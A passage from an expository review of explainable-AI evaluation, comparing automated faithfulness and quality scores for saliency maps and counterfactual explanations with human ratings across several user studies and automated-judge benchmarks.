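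The experiment shows that saliency maps can mislead people without making them less confident, but it does not show whether the maps were wrong or people misread them. It used two attribution methods, and whenever one conveyed the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one. If one of the two maps always pointed to the wrong concept, people who read both perfectly would still be right only half the time.

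### Ratings of counterfactuals

Much of the research comparing counterfactual scores with human opinion uses tables of data instead of images. A counterfactual might be that a model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had smelled different. The distance and realism scores for tables resemble those for images, but reading a short list of changes is very different from spotting an edit in a photograph.

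In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) chose 85 counterfactuals, 25 or 30 from each of three tabular datasets (mushrooms, obesity and heart disease). Each of the 167 participants judged 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

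The researchers compared the ratings with seven automated scores. Three measured how many features had changed, how far the new example was from the original and how close it was to the training data. The others were:

- diversity, which is high if the changed features are unrelated to one another
- an oracle score, which here multiplies the target-class probabilities from two models
- a trust score, which is high if the new example lies much closer to its predicted class than to any other
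- completeness, which is high if the changes affect the features that mattered most to the model

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the average of the five ratings. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the average rating. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The overall figures hide differences between the three datasets. The number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom dataset (−0.38 to −0.64). Diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings in the obesity dataset (0.37 to 0.52). No correlations were significant in the heart disease dataset. However, with so few counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger.

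The direction of these correlations is also uncertain. The answers ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", so low numbers were better. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. The paper does not mention a reversal, and its average ratings, mostly around 2, seem to be on the original scale. If they did not reverse the scale, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. Either way, diversity correlated with the ratings in opposite directions in two of the datasets, so it can't serve as a general substitute for human opinion.

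Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They trained five types of model on each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. On average, every type that gave usable results predicted worse than guessing the mean rating. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations accounted for 33% of the variation, but the average combination accounted for only 7%. The best of 127 combinations will look good partly by chance. The poor results are only weak evidence that the scores contain no useful information, because a model with seven inputs and fewer than 25 training examples would predict poorly even if the scores were moderately good.

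*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success, but with human ratings as the inputs. The 206 participants each rated 30 short written scenarios, based on tabular data, for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. One scenario described a woman with a below-average salary and stated that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

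After excluding ten participants, Domnich and colleagues explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction from the other seven ratings, and about 72% for scenarios not used to fit the model. The strongest predictors were feasibility, meaning whether the person could realistically make the change, and trust that the change would have the promised effect. Satisfaction, rated on a six-point scale, was about 0.36 points higher for each additional point in either rating. The other five ratings alone explained 58% of the variation.

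These figures don't show that an automated score could predict satisfaction equally well. The same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario, so a good general impression would raise most of them together. Feasibility also has no obvious equivalent for many image counterfactuals, since a change such as giving the finch a sparrow's streaks isn't meant to be made to the real bird. Most importantly, Domnich and colleagues had rewritten some of the scenarios to cover a wider range of quality. A rewritten scenario may no longer describe the model's behaviour, and the participants couldn't tell whether it did, so their satisfaction can't be a measure of faithfulness.

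Domnich and colleagues also cite two earlier user studies with opposite results. In one, counterfactuals increased people's satisfaction and trust without significantly improving their predictions, so a high rating does not guarantee understanding. In the other, counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the model, as measured by their predictions, but did not reliably increase their trust.

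The main evidence about images comes from *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), by Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues. They asked people to make counterfactuals for images that a network had misclassified, and compared these with counterfactuals from several algorithms. People made larger edits than the algorithms did, and their images looked more like typical members of the target class. A score that is higher for smaller changes would therefore rank the human edits below the algorithms' edits. This is a good argument against using closeness to measure what people find natural, but a weaker one about faithfulness, because the people drew what the class looks like to them and did not know what the network responded to.

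### Automated judges of human taste

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers train software to predict their results. The largest such effort for images is PASTA, a dataset and scoring system that Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues presented in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026). They collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images from four datasets. Some methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, produce saliency maps, while others explain an answer through a list of named concepts. The annotators generally preferred the maps.

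The annotators answered six questions about the explanations. The first asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class, and the next three concerned trust, ease of understanding and accessibility to a wide range of people. The last two asked how much the explanation seemed to change after the researchers perturbed the image, which the movement scores measure automatically.

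Kazmierczak and colleagues predict the ratings by drawing the saliency map over the photograph and passing the picture through a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. A small second network turns the model's output into a score. The table gives the rank correlation between these scores and the most common human rating, using the vision-language model that did best on the first question. The test used images and explanation methods that had not appeared in training. The last column compares a randomly chosen annotator with the most common rating.

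| Question | PASTA-score | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable by many people | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Change after a light perturbation | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong perturbation | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The software was therefore a moderate predictor for two questions and a poor one for the rest. The gap between software and people may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because each explanation had only five ratings and the chosen annotator's own rating probably helped determine which was most common.

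Even a perfect version of PASTA could fail to measure faithfulness, because it receives the photograph, the map and the class name, but not the network. Suppose one network recognises finches by their beaks and another by lichen, and an attribution method draws the same beak map for both. The map is faithful only to the first network, but PASTA has to give it the same score for both. Predicting human ratings more accurately can't fix this, because the annotators also judged the map by its appearance. The problem is clearest in the first question, which asks people how they would explain the class themselves.

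Kazmierczak and colleagues optimised RISE for the PASTA-score by making it choose masks partly or entirely by their predicted human rating. In one example, relying entirely on the rating raised the PASTA-score from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut a faithfulness correlation from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to mark irrelevant regions and leave out others. In a second example, the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.069 to 0.067. The researchers warn that an explainer built only for human preferences would neglect the network's real behaviour.

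A milder use of the score is to run many attribution methods and pick the map with the highest PASTA-score for each image. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people can have more appealing explanations without losing faithfulness. That may be true of this selection, but both figures are so close to zero that we can learn little from the comparison about faithful maps.

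In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used a general language model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. The model rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness, while playing one of four roles, from a machine-learning developer to a user with no technical background. The study covers only tabular data.

To compare the model's ratings with people's, the researchers asked 48 participants to rate explanations of a single case, about whether a telephone customer would leave. The rank correlation between the average human and model ratings was 0.693. The calculation used 32 pairs of ratings, covering only four explanations on eight qualities each.

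Combining ratings of different qualities can overstate how well people and the model agree. If both rate every explanation higher for clarity than for actionability, their ratings will correlate well even if they disagree about which explanation is best. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from −0.894 for actionability to 1.0 for simplicity and transparency. For faithfulness it was 0.8, but with four explanations and no ties, a random order would match at least that well one time in six.

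The model's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the tabular equivalent of the deletion test, with a correlation of −0.127, where a positive value would mean agreement. The ratings correlated much more strongly with three measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75. Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect the difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was generally more stable and was also rated higher.

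The prompt may explain this preference. It included the explanation, the type of model and the name of the explanation method, but gave the judge no way to run the model. Across the benchmark, the choice of method accounted for most of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, with an effect size of 0.87 out of 1. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been rating SHAP's reputation instead of the explanation itself. Removing the method's name, or swapping the names of two methods, would test whether the ratings depend on the name.

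### Two readings of a weak correlation

A weak correlation between automated scores and human results may mean that the scores do not measure what matters to users. The fox experiment is the clearest example. If a network confuses two species because their faces look alike, a map that marks the face can be entirely faithful without helping anyone predict which species the network will choose. In the studies Müller reviewed, people consistently did better when researchers combined saliency maps with information about what the network found in the marked region, such as similar examples from the dataset. A faithfulness score for the map alone would not reflect this improvement. The larger edits that people drew suggest that distance scores for counterfactuals have a similar limitation.

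The correlation may also be weak because people can't see whether an explanation is faithful, as Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018. Müller summarises later user studies, also led by Adebayo, in which people decided whether to recommend a faulty network. Saliency maps made them more critical of networks that relied on spurious correlations. But when the researchers reset some of the network's weights or trained it on wrong labels, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the predicted labels. Similarly, the students who rated maps from adversarially robust networks much more highly had no way to check whether those maps were more faithful.

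For preferences and ratings, the second explanation is more convincing. A faithfulness score should differ from people's ratings whenever a network has learned something they would not expect, so a very high correlation between the two would be suspicious. The first explanation is more convincing for prediction, where people had a fair chance to use the information in the map. For decisions, the salient-object control suggests that the task may not depend on faithfulness at all. If it doesn't, a weak correlation can't be used to judge the scores.

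An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using a network with a known shortcut, such as the lichen. One group would see a correct map, another would see an attractive but wrong one, and a third would see no map. Everyone would predict the network's answers to new photographs, and the two groups with maps would also rate them. If people predicted better with the correct map but rated the wrong one higher, their ratings would be a poor guide to faithfulness. If an automated score also ranked the wrong map higher, it would be a poor guide too. If the correct map did not improve predictions, as happened with the oracle, the experiment could not use human performance to validate any score.
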